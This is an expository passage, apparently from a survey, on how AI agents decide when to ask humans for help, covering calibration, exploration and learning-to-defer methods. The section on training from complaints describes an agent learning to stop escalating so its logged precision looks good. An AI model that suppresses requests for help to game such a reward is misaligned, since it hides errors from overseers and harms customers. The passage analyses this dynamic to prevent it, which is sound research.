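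Selective labels also distort comparisons when the person deciding knows something that isn't in the data. A judge may notice a defendant's behaviour in court, and a user may interrupt an agent because of a conversation with a colleague. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two assumptions to get precise estimates. Among cases with the same recorded features, whether a case has a label must be unrelated to what the label would be, and every kind of case must have some chance of being labelled. An agent can satisfy both assumptions by getting labels for some cases chosen at random, but a log of users' interruptions probably satisfies neither.

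### The trade-off between mistakes and extra requests

Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, work out how well any system can learn under these conditions. Their example is a smart speaker that can classify a request itself or send it to a slower, more accurate model in the cloud. The speaker receives the right answer only when it sends the request.

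Their simplest algorithm starts with a list of candidate rules. For each case, a rule gives either a decision or an instruction to ask. The algorithm deletes a rule as soon as a helper's answer proves it wrong. If the remaining rules agree on a case, the agent follows them. If they disagree, the agent asks with probability p, and otherwise makes a decision that one of them recommends. A higher p exposes bad rules sooner, which keeps mistakes to the order of 1/p, but over T tasks it can add about p × T requests beyond those the best error-free rule on the list would have made. Setting p to 1/T^μ, for a chosen μ between 0 and 1, gives on the order of T^μ mistakes and T^(1−μ) extra requests.

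Ignoring constants, μ = 1/2 means about 100 mistakes and 100 extra requests over 10,000 tasks, while μ = 1/4 means about 10 mistakes and 1,000 extra requests. The product stays at 10,000, so halving the mistakes doubles the extra requests. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a better trade-off as T grows. An agent that starts without knowing which rule is right therefore cannot learn quickly, rarely err and hardly ever ask, all at once. Both rates do fall as the number of tasks grows. With μ = 1/2 and a million tasks, there are about 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 extra requests, each 0.1% of tasks instead of 1%.

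These figures describe how the totals grow and are not forecasts. With 600 candidate rules, 10,000 tasks and p = 1%, the theorem's actual limit on mistakes exceeds five million, far more than the number of tasks. The theorem also assumes that the helper is always right. In experiments on images and gas-sensor readings, a variant of the algorithm came close to the best results possible in hindsight with every label known. All 600 rules in those experiments made errors, so the researchers had to let each rule make a few mistakes before the algorithm deleted it.

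### Estimating what the log leaves out

Suppose the agent handles 10,000 tasks and escalates 1,000 of them. The ordinary log shows 400 needed escalations, 600 unneeded ones, and no tasks that the agent should have escalated but didn't, so its apparent recall is 100%.

The shop now also sends a random 5% of the other 9,000 tasks, or 450, for help. Help matters in 18 of them. Each sampled task represents 20 tasks, so the estimate for all 9,000 is 18 × 20 = 360. Adding the 400 above the threshold gives an estimated 760 cases where help matters, 47% of them in the part of the log that showed nothing wrong. With a sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be between 36% and 58%.

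This calculation is called inverse-probability weighting. Let pᵢ be the probability that case i goes to a helper, and let gᵢ be 1 if help mattered and 0 otherwise. The estimated number of cases where help mattered is the sum of gᵢ / pᵢ over the cases that went to a helper. A case with a 5% chance of review appears one time in 20 and then counts 20 times, so on average it counts once. Cases above the threshold always go to a helper, so their weight is 1. Without the weights, the shop would find that help mattered in 29% of cases (418 of the 1,450 reviewed), while the weighted estimate for all 10,000 is 7.6%. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm divides by the same probability when it updates its threshold.

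The probabilities don't have to be equal. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,000 tasks have scores just below the threshold, and the shop reviews 25% of those and 2.5% of the rest, again making 450 reviews. If it finds 40 needed cases in the first group and 5 in the second, the estimate is 40 × 4 + 5 × 40 = 360, as before. The agent has now corrected 45 errors instead of 18 with the same amount of labour, but the estimate of the total is slightly less precise because each case found in the second group adds 40 to it.

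At $4 per request and $100 per error, the original 450 reviews cost $1,800 and prevented $1,800 in errors, so the information had no net cost. But if help matters in an average of 4% of tasks below the threshold, there is almost certainly an identifiable group of those tasks where it matters more often, and the agent should already have been asking about that group.

### How training on complaints leads to silence

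Employees notice unneeded requests because these waste their time, but they don't notice the requests that the agent never sends. Suppose a developer trains the agent only on their complaints, subtracting a point for each request that an employee marks as unneeded. If v is the probability that help would matter, the expected score is −(1 − v) for asking and zero for acting alone. The agent does best by never asking, even when that probability is 95%.

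The same thing can happen gradually. Suppose the agent asks about groups A, B and C of the four groups of refund requests used earlier. Each month, the shop tells the agent to stop asking about the group that generates the most complaints.

| Agent asks about | Requests | Complaints | Precision in the log | Missed escalations, absent from the log | True total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 400 | 306 | 24% | 6 | $2,200 |
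| A and B | 200 | 116 | 42% | 16 | $2,400 |
| A only | 80 | 20 | 75% | 40 | $4,320 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | None | 100 | $10,000 |

Complaints fall at every step, and precision rises until there are no requests left to measure, but the true cost more than quadruples. The shop also loses the means to discover this, because the agent gets no new labels for group C once it stops asking about those cases. If a change in the returns policy then makes help valuable for group C, the agent's score for those cases will stay as low as before.

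A better reward gives credit for needed escalations. If the agent gains $96 for each one (the $100 error it avoids, less the $4 request) and loses $4 for each unneeded one, asking has a positive expected reward when v exceeds 0.04, the threshold that follows from the costs. Trinh and colleagues use a similar reward. It penalises irrelevant questions, but also gives the agent credit at the end of a task for the share of all blockers, or gaps in the task, that its questions uncovered. They can calculate that share because their benchmark lists every blocker. A shop has no such list, so even with a well-designed reward it needs labels from cases the agent would have handled alone.

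### Repairs and their limits

Exploratory requests, such as the 450 random ones above, supply labels for cases below the threshold before any harm occurs. They take up employees' time and make some customers wait, which may be unacceptable in an emergency. They also use up reviewers' attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that every escalation nudges the reviewer towards rubber-stamping, and 96% of the exploratory requests in the example above were unneeded. If the shop marks these requests as random checks, employees may take them less seriously than the rest, which would make the estimate too low.

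The exploration rate can rise with the number of mistakes the agent finds. In *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020) train a system to predict when an expert would disagree with a heuristic labelling rule. When the system predicts agreement, it still consults the expert with probability √((m + 1)/t), where t is the number of cases checked so far and m is the number of mistakes. The formula comes from Helmbold, Littlestone and Long. After 100 checks, the probability is 10% if the system has made no mistakes and 30% if it has made eight.

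Where errors are irreversible, exploration protects only the cases it happens to select, so a 5% rate still lets 95% of mistaken deletions go ahead. Letting the agent act alone on cases it would normally escalate, to see whether it needed help, would be worse. That would put customers' data at risk to save employees' time, and it is unnecessary if the agent records its plan before asking.

Inverse-probability weighting requires no work beyond the reviews, but it cannot compensate for cases that had no chance of review. If the shop exempts its largest business customers from random checks, weighting cannot account for the agent's errors with them. It is also little use for rare disasters. If 2 of the 9,000 unescalated tasks contain a catastrophic error, a 5% sample will miss both about 90% of the time and produce an estimate of zero. That estimate is not enough reason to let the agent delete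 records unsupervised.

The shop can also audit work the agent did without asking for help. Nobody has to wait for these reviews, so employees can do them when they are less busy. The auditor should reach a decision before seeing the agent's, to avoid approving it by habit. Auditors can also choose the order of the cases. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, prove that this freedom can greatly reduce mistakes when labels are free of noise. For example, if help matters for every case above some unknown score and for none below it, an auditor can start with the highest score and work down until reaching a case where help didn't matter, which marks the boundary. The advantage is smaller with noisy labels. An audit also comes too late for the customer if the agent has already done something irreversible. If the shop finds an error it can repair, it should correct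 it for the customer as well as add the new label to its training data.

Delayed outcomes, such as complaints, disputed payments and software failures, need no reviewers, but they arrive late and mostly from people with a reason to speak up. A customer wrongly refused a refund may complain, while one wrongly paid $180 will not, so an agent that learns from complaints alone will become too generous. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) adds that a bad decision can turn out well, because outcomes also depend on luck. An agent that deletes a folder without checking for a backup has decided badly even if a backup turns out to exist. Luck averages out over thousands of refunds, but a shop cannot wait for thousands of deletions. If the agent has to get approval for every such action, the shop can learn from the helpers' decisions before the agent acts.

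## Estimating how likely help is to matter

Labels from past requests show where help mattered. To apply them to a new request, the system needs a score it can compute before anyone helps. Most available signals estimate the agent's chance of being wrong, which matches the value of help only if the helper is always right. Developers usually start with these signals anyway, because they require no data about the helper.

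### Where a score can come from

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. The refund agent decides what it would do, then states, for example, a 90% chance that the decision is right. This works with any model and adds only a few words of output. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) tested two questions: how likely a proposed answer is to be true, and, before any answer is proposed, how likely the model is to know it. Models did well on both, but their answers to the second were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task. Stated confidence may also barely vary. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) found that a small agent gave exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks in one test.

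A second method is to run the model several times and measure how often the answers agree. If four of five runs refuse the refund, the agreement is 80%. One variant, semantic entropy, first groups answers that mean the same thing. Five runs take five times as much computation as one, and the agent needs a safe copy of its working environment, since it cannot issue the same refund five times. On long tasks, disagreement is also hard to interpret, because there may be several good next steps. The runs can also agree on a wrong answer, since a model that misreads the returns policy may misread it every time.

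Token probabilities take much less computation. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and computes a probability for each one, so the system can average these probabilities over an answer. Developers need access to the probabilities, which not every provider offers. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, explain that this signal fails over many steps because an early mistake can lead to a final answer that is wrong but very confident. If the refund agent opens the wrong customer's order, everything it writes afterwards may follow naturally from that order, and averaging over the whole run can hide the one doubtful step. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, therefore uses labelled runs to learn how token probabilities relate to success.

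The fourth option is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled cases. Its input is the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. A probe needs very little extra computation per case, but developers need labels and access to the model's internals. Without that access, they can train a classifier on text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Such a classifier can learn that customs disputes often go wrong, but an embedding of the customer's message contains no information about what the agent did next.

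Zhang and colleagues instead summarise an agent's whole run in 48 features, such as the number of steps and how token probabilities changed between them. A simple logistic regression turns these into a probability of success. With only 100 to 400 labelled runs, it had lower and more stable errors than neural networks that read the full sequence of probabilities. Working well with few labels matters to a shop that pays for each one. Gaps in the labels also affect any learned score, so the shop should include the randomly reviewed cases in training, with the weights described earlier.

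### Calibration and discrimination

A constant score, like the 0.1 in the earlier example, can be calibrated but lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher scores to the cases where help matters. Researchers commonly report three measures:

- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** puts cases with similar scores into groups. In each group, it takes the gap between the average score and the observed frequency, then averages the gaps, weighted by group size.
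- **The Brier score** is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if help mattered and 0 if it did not. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better.
- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random case where help matters has a higher score than a random case where it does not. Ties count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

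Suppose help matters in four of ten refund requests. One system scores every request 0.4. A second system scores five requests 0.9, and help matters in three of them. It scores the other five 0.7, and help matters in one of them. The last row shows the second system after its scores are corrected to the observed frequencies, with 0.9 becoming 0.6 and 0.7 becoming 0.2.

| Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
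|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 for every request | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

For the second system, the gaps are 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so the ECE is 0.40. Pairing each of the 4 requests that need help with each of the 6 that do not gives 24 pairs. The request that needs help scores higher in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and scores lower in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71.

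The second system has a worse Brier score than the constant, although only the second system's scores distinguish between the requests. Suppose an error on one of these requests costs $10 and asking costs $4, so the threshold for asking is 0.40. With the second system's scores, the agent asks about all ten requests, which costs $40. With the constant score, the cost is also $40, whether the agent asks about every request or none. With the corrected scores, the agent asks about five requests and misses one that needed help, which costs $30 in total.

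Real signals can also do well on AUROC but badly on ECE, or the reverse. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) compared ways of predicting whether a model had correctly answered questions from the HotpotQA dataset. The average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72 but an ECE of 0.36, because the model usually settled on an answer while reasoning and then gave its tokens probabilities near 1. A simple probe had an ECE of 0.10 but an AUROC of only 0.55. A developer who looked only at ECE would choose the probe, even though the token probabilities rank the answers much better and can be recalibrated.

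### Recalibrating a score

Recalibration uses labelled cases to convert raw scores into realistic probabilities. Platt scaling fits a curve with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* × score + *b*)).

In the example, *a* = 9.0 and *b* = −7.7 turn 0.9 into 0.6 and 0.7 into 0.2. Temperature scaling is similar but has only one adjustable number, which makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. It sorts the cases by score and merges neighboring groups wherever the higher-scoring group needed help less often than the one below it. This produces a step function that never decreases, which can fit irregular errors but requires more labels.

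These methods make the threshold meaningful again but hardly change the ranking. Platt scaling keeps the cases in the same order as long as *a* is positive, and isotonic regression at most creates some ties. Zhang and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the token probabilities of an agent's last step on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.14, while the AUROC stayed at 0.61. Their classifier raised the AUROC to 0.71 by using information from the rest of the run.

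A developer can improve the ranking somewhat by recalibrating each kind of case separately, which *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes as common practice. For the agent that is overconfident only about foreign orders, a separate calibration curve for foreign orders moves them up the queue relative to domestic ones but doesn't change the ranking within either group.

### How well models predict their own failures

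Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave ten models coding tasks from the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark and asked them to estimate their chance of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four models gave final estimates that separated successes from failures significantly better than their estimates after the first step.

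In another experiment, the researchers offered models a series of nine coding contracts, each of which earned the model $1 if it succeeded and lost it $1 if it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. The models overestimated their chances of success, but their decisions were roughly rational given those estimates. With experience, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and earned more. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had in effect learned a better threshold for accepting contracts without getting better at telling which ones it could solve.

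Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had a second agent estimate the chance that the agent doing the work would succeed on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Both agents were built on the same model. The second agent made one estimate from the task and the existing code, and another after seeing the finished change.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
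|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished work did not help any of the models rank the tasks, perhaps because a plausible-looking change is reassuring. With only 100 tasks, though, the differences between the two AUROC columns could be due to chance. Claude's confidence fell during the work in 97% of its runs, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. An agent that asked for help when its confidence dropped would therefore have done so almost indiscriminately.

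The researchers also told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. This reduced GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.30, but only by lowering its estimates about equally for good and bad work. The extra review more than doubled the cost, and Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 0.01 without it. For Claude and Gemini, the estimates fell more on failed tasks, so looking for bugs may have added information, although the effect was not statistically significant.

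More recent models vary in how well they predict their own success. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success on command-line tasks from two benchmarks before starting, then let them try each task 32 times. GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on the other. Two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, both GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

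In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), coding agents rebuilt programs and then estimated their own scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores, but Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its own by more than 10 points. A correction fitted to Opus 4.8 would therefore have made Opus 5's estimates worse. Yet Opus 5 greatly overestimated its score on one large program, where it and GPT-5.6 Sol both estimated about 70% but scored below 15%.

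Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The researchers excluded 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model's average forecast for the remaining 87 was 62%, but it resolved only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.35, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for forecasting 50% every time. The selection probably explains part of the gap between the forecasts and the results, because a list of problems that look easy to the model will include many whose difficulty it has underestimated.

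Even so, the AUROC was 0.71. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance of resolving, and 5 of the other 70. These forecasts would be misleading as literal probabilities, but a mathematician could use them to decide which problems to try first. Recalibration would help this model far more than Gemini 3 Pro, whose estimates barely distinguished success from failure.

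### Training for calibrated confidence

Standard reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers and gives the same zero to a cautious wrong answer as to a confident one. Damani and colleagues add a penalty for badly stated confidence, in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated probability of being correct, the reward is

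*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

The second term is the Brier score for one answer. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model does best on average by stating the true probability. If the answer has a chance *p* of being correct, the average penalty is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *q* = *p*. The average reward is then *p*², so it is higher for answers that are more likely to be correct.

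With the penalty alone, the model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and receive a perfect score. The same trick can work when a logarithmic penalty is subtracted from the reward for being correct. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer. The Brier penalty prevents this because it can never exceed 1, the reward for being correct.

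On HotpotQA, RLCR gave a 7-billion-parameter model an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 after standard training. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62% and 63%, and the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69. Asking the model with standard training to reason about its uncertainty reduced its ECE only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. On six other datasets, RLCR's average ECE was 0.21, better than the 0.46 from standard training but still too high for a threshold calculated from costs. A shop would need to recalibrate the model on its own requests. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

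Hathidara adapts the reward to agents by scoring the confidence stated at each step against whether the whole task succeeds. In a text game of household tasks, training reduced a small agent's ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of that improvement came from learning that success was rare. Discrimination improved less, with the AUROC in the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent became better at recognising at the start which tasks it would fail, but no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a second game, it did become better at telling such attempts apart during the first few steps.

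Hathidara also found that evaluating such scores on all steps pooled together can be misleading. In the pooled evaluation, a score that simply fell with each step matched or beat the trained confidence, because long attempts often fail. In the first three steps, however, that score was no better than chance. An agent relying on it would therefore ask for help only after most of the effort had been wasted, despite the good pooled result.

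### Predicting the benefit of asking

All these methods predict whether the agent will succeed. To predict whether help will matter, developers can train on the difference the helper makes. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, do this for a safety monitor that flags high-stakes conversations with a language model. A cheap probe checks every conversation and can send some to a larger model. For each training example, the researchers calculate

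delegation value = helper's probability for the correct label − probe's probability for the correct label.

A value near 1 means the helper corrects a serious mistake, and a value near −1 means it spoils a right answer. A second probe learns to predict this value from the same activations, since the correct label is unknown for a new conversation.

Two cases show how this differs from asking when the first probe is uncertain. In one, the first probe correctly classified a medical query about a wrist scan as low-stakes, but its score was among the more uncertain ones. The uncertainty rule therefore sent the query to the larger model, which got it wrong. The second probe predicted a delegation value of −0.66 and did not delegate the query. In the other case, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The first probe confidently classified the conversation as low-stakes, so the uncertainty rule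 did not delegate it. The second probe sent it to the larger model, which corrected the mistake.

When the monitor could send up to 35% of cases to a strong helper, choosing them by predicted benefit gave 2.8 percentage points more accuracy than choosing them by uncertainty. With a helper that was usually worse than the first probe, the advantage was 6.6 points. The monitor stopped sending cases to this weak helper at about 35%, even when its budget allowed 80%, because further requests no longer improved the results. The benefit is still hard to predict. The rank correlation between predicted and actual benefit was only 0.33 for the strong helper and 0.57 for the weak one, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

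The researchers also tried a yes-or-no target that counted only corrections, like the definition Kiyani and colleagues use for tasks with checkable answers. It worked about as well as the full difference with the strong helper, but with the weak one, accuracy was 3.8 points lower when half the cases went to the helper. This fits the earlier point that spoiled answers matter most when the helper is unreliable.

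Developers can instead estimate the helper's chance of being right and subtract the agent's. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) recommends giving the estimator of the helper's accuracy the model's output as an input, along with the case. Otherwise, the estimator has to learn for itself every distinction that the model's confidence depends on.

Both approaches need training cases for which the shop knows the agent's plan, the helper's decision and the correct outcome. Pona and colleagues used 1,380 such examples. At $4 per request, that many employee decisions would cost the shop $5,520, plus the cost of establishing which were correct. If employees rarely make mistakes, a probe that predicts the agent's errors would select nearly the same requests as a benefit probe and could use cheaper labels. A benefit probe also becomes outdated when the helper changes, even if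 the agent stays the same.

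## Learning from labelled examples when to abstain or defer

A developer with labelled cases can train the whole rule for when to ask, instead of estimating a score and then choosing a threshold. The training minimises a loss, a number that increases with wrong answers and requests for help. Researchers began with systems that could only decline to answer, and later added a helper whose mistakes also add to the loss.

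### Error against the share of cases answered

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) uses the term selective classification for systems that may decline to answer. In such a system, a predictor proposes an answer, and a rule accepts it only if the predictor's confidence reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

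Suppose the refund agent decides ten requests, sorted here from its most confident decision to its least. Each row shows what happens if the threshold is set to that row's confidence.

| Confidence | Agent's decision | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.98 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.96 | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.93 | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.90 | Right | 50% | 20% |
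| 0.86 | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.80 | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.71 | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.64 | Right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.55 | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

With a threshold of 0.86, the agent answers six requests and gets one wrong, so its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 1/6, or 17%. Plotting the last two columns gives the risk-coverage curve. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes the area under this curve as a popular summary. Here the area is 0.15, the average of the last column, and lower is better.

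*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares a system's curve with the one it would have if it ranked every right answer above every wrong one. With that ranking, the agent could answer 70% of requests without error, and the area under its curve would be 0.06. Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap between the two curves to five sources: cases nobody could predict from the information given, a predictor that is too weak, poor ranking, chance variation in small samples, and practical problems such as a change in the cases. Recalibration barely narrows the gap because it hardly changes the ranking.

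A developer can also choose an acceptable error rate first, then set the threshold to meet it. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) did this for a trained image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The method guaranteed, with 99.9% probability, that the correct label would be among the classifier's five best guesses for at least 98% of the images it answered. The classifier answered almost 60% of all the images and abstained on the rest.

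The curve leaves out the cases the system declines. At 60% coverage, the shop's employees still have to decide four refund requests, and the curve is the same whether they get all of them right or none.

### Learning with rejection

*Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) assigns a loss of 0 to a right answer, 1 to a wrong answer, and *c* to a rejection, which means declining to answer. One of its examples of a rejection is a telephone system that routes a call to a customer representative. For a choice between two answers, *c* has to be below 1/2, since a coin flip has an average loss of 1/2. The refund agent's *c* is 4/100, or 0.04.

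If the predictor's probabilities are exactly right, the best policy is Chow's, which abstains when confidence falls below a threshold. Cortes and colleagues show that a threshold can fail when the predictor is too simple, and they train a separate rejection function alongside the predictor.

For example, suppose a simple model pays refunds to customers whose accounts are more than 12 months old and refuses the rest. Its confidence grows with the distance from 12 months. The model is nearly always right, except about accounts opened this month, which belong to a mix of fraudsters and honest first-time customers. The agent should ask about those, but the model is confident about them because they are as far below the cutoff as an account can be. A confidence threshold high enough to send them to an employee would also send almost every other account less than two years old, even though the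 model is nearly always right about those. A separate rejection function can learn to ask about just the new accounts.

### Learning to defer

A fixed penalty for rejection treats every request for help as equally useful. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced it with the helper's actual loss on each case, so the system is penalized for its own errors when it answers and for the helper's when it defers. They called this learning to defer, and proved that learning with rejection is the special case in which the helper's loss is always the same, as it would be for a helper who never errs.

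Their example is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and can defer to a doctor. The model is unreliable on melanomas that lack pigment, so a system trained with a fixed penalty for deferring would defer those patients to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising these melanomas, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. For the same reason, a system should defer less often on a group that the helper treats unfairly.

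Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state that when only errors count, the system should ideally defer if the helper is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. If asking also has a cost, the helper's chance of being right has to exceed the model's by more than c_l/c_w, as before. The new problem is to learn both chances from examples.

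### Why training needs a substitute loss

Neural networks learn by making small changes that reduce a loss. This doesn't work when the loss is the total from the agent's decisions on past cases, because a small change to the agent's scores usually leaves its decisions, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Suppose the agent scores "refuse" at 2.0 and "ask" at 1.9, and refusing is wrong. Raising the score for "ask" to 1.95 is an improvement, but the agent still refuses and the loss stays at 1. The loss drops only when "ask" scores higher than "refuse", and it drops all at once.

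Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a substitute that changes smoothly with the scores. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and no limit on what the model can represent, also minimises the original loss. A system trained on an inconsistent surrogate could minimise it perfectly and still ask for help in the wrong cases. Mozannar and Sontag point out that the loss used by Madras and colleagues is inconsistent.

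### A loss with an extra "defer" class

Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more possible answer. The refund agent then has three options, "pay", "refuse" and "ask", and a standard function called softmax turns their scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For each training case, the loss is

−ln *p*(correct answer) − [helper right] × ln *p*(ask),

where [helper right] is 1 if the helper's answer was correct and 0 otherwise.

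Suppose the agent gives "pay" a probability of 0.5, "refuse" 0.2 and "ask" 0.3, and paying is correct. The answer term is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. If the employee would also have paid, the deferral term adds −ln 0.3 = 1.20, for a total of 1.90. Training can reduce the total by moving probability from "refuse" to the other two options. If the employee would have refused, the deferral term is zero, and training moves probability from both "refuse" and "ask" to "pay".

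To see why the loss is consistent, take a group of requests that look identical to the agent. Paying is right for 60% of them and refusing for 40%, while the employee is right for 90%. The average loss is

−0.6 ln *p*(pay) − 0.4 ln *p*(refuse) − 0.9 ln *p*(ask).

It is lowest when the probabilities are proportional to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, or about 0.32, 0.21 and 0.47. "Ask" has the highest probability, so the agent defers. If the employee were right only 55% of the time, "pay" would have the highest probability instead. The option with the highest probability is always the one most likely to be right, as the ideal rule requires.

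A more general version of the loss includes the cost of asking. It weights each option's term by the highest cost minus that option's own cost. When paying is correct and the employee agrees, paying costs $0, refusing $100 and asking $4, so the weights are 100, 0 and 96. If paying is correct but the employee disagrees, asking costs $104, and the weights become 104, 4 and 0. Minimising this loss leads to choosing the option with the lowest expected cost.

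### What the one-versus-all version repairs

The probability of "ask" differs from the helper's chance of being right. In the example, the probability of "ask" is 0.47, while the helper is right 90% of the time. A developer can calculate the helper's chance as *p*(ask) / (1 − *p*(ask)), which gives 0.9. But training doesn't prevent *p*(ask) from exceeding 0.5, and when it does, the formula gives a result above 1.

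Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, tested how often the estimated chance that an expert is right comes out above 1. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the others. The estimate was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images.

To fix this, Verma and Nalisnick train a separate yes-or-no output for each answer, and another for whether the helper is right. Each output gives its own probability between 0 and 1. The expected calibration error for the helper's accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 7.6% for the original method with its impossible values capped at 1. The new loss is also consistent, and systems trained with it were about as accurate or better across their tasks. But the probabilities of the possible answers no longer have to add up to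 1, and Verma and Nalisnick warn that the approach might work poorly with little data or very uneven classes.

A system can defer in the right cases even when these probabilities are wrong, as long as it gives the best option the highest score. The shop needs accurate probabilities to later change the penalty for asking without retraining the system, or to tell employees how reliable their decisions are expected to be.

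### Training together or adding deferral later

In joint training, the model learns to answer and to defer at the same time, so it can concentrate on the cases it will answer itself. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate the advantage with a simple classifier that can fit only one of two groups. A version for the shop shows how large this advantage can be.

Suppose a shop gives customers 30 days to return domestic orders and 60 days to return foreign ones, but the model can learn only one cutoff. The shop receives 600 return requests for domestic orders and 400 for foreign ones, and half of each group arrives between day 30 and day 60. In that period, employees decide correctly on all the domestic requests and 70% of the foreign ones.

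| Training | Cutoff learned | Requests for help | Errors with helpers | Total cost | Errors with no helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model first, deferral added later | 30 days | 200 foreign | 60 | $6,800 | 200 |
| Joint | 60 days | 300 domestic | 0 | $1,200 | 300 |

A model trained alone learns the cutoff that suits the larger group, which leaves employees with the cases they find hardest. With joint training, the model handles those cases and employees handle the larger group. But the jointly trained model is worse when nobody is available to help, for example at night. The advantage of joint training would disappear if the model could learn both cutoffs, since it would then need no help.

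*Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (Liu, Regol and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which joint training gave substantially better accuracy from the same number of examples. Even so, most developers of agents will probably have to add deferral after the model is trained. Retraining a large language model is expensive, and a developer who rents one from a provider may be unable to change it at all. This two-stage approach, which Mao calls crucial in applications, treats the fixed model as one more helper and trains only a router, which chooses who handles each case. If the employees change, the shop can retrain the router without changing the model.

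### Guarantees for limited models

Consistency assumes that training can choose any function, but a real model is limited, like the one with a single cutoff. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) therefore test whether minimising the surrogate within the model's limits finds a system that makes no errors, whenever such a system exists within those limits. In the returns example, a 60-day cutoff with 300 domestic requests sent to employees is such a system. The losses of Mozannar and Sontag and of Verma and Nalisnick do not always pass this test. Mao, Mohri and Zhong designed losses that do, for any number of helpers, both for joint training and, under some further assumptions, for adding deferral to a fixed model.

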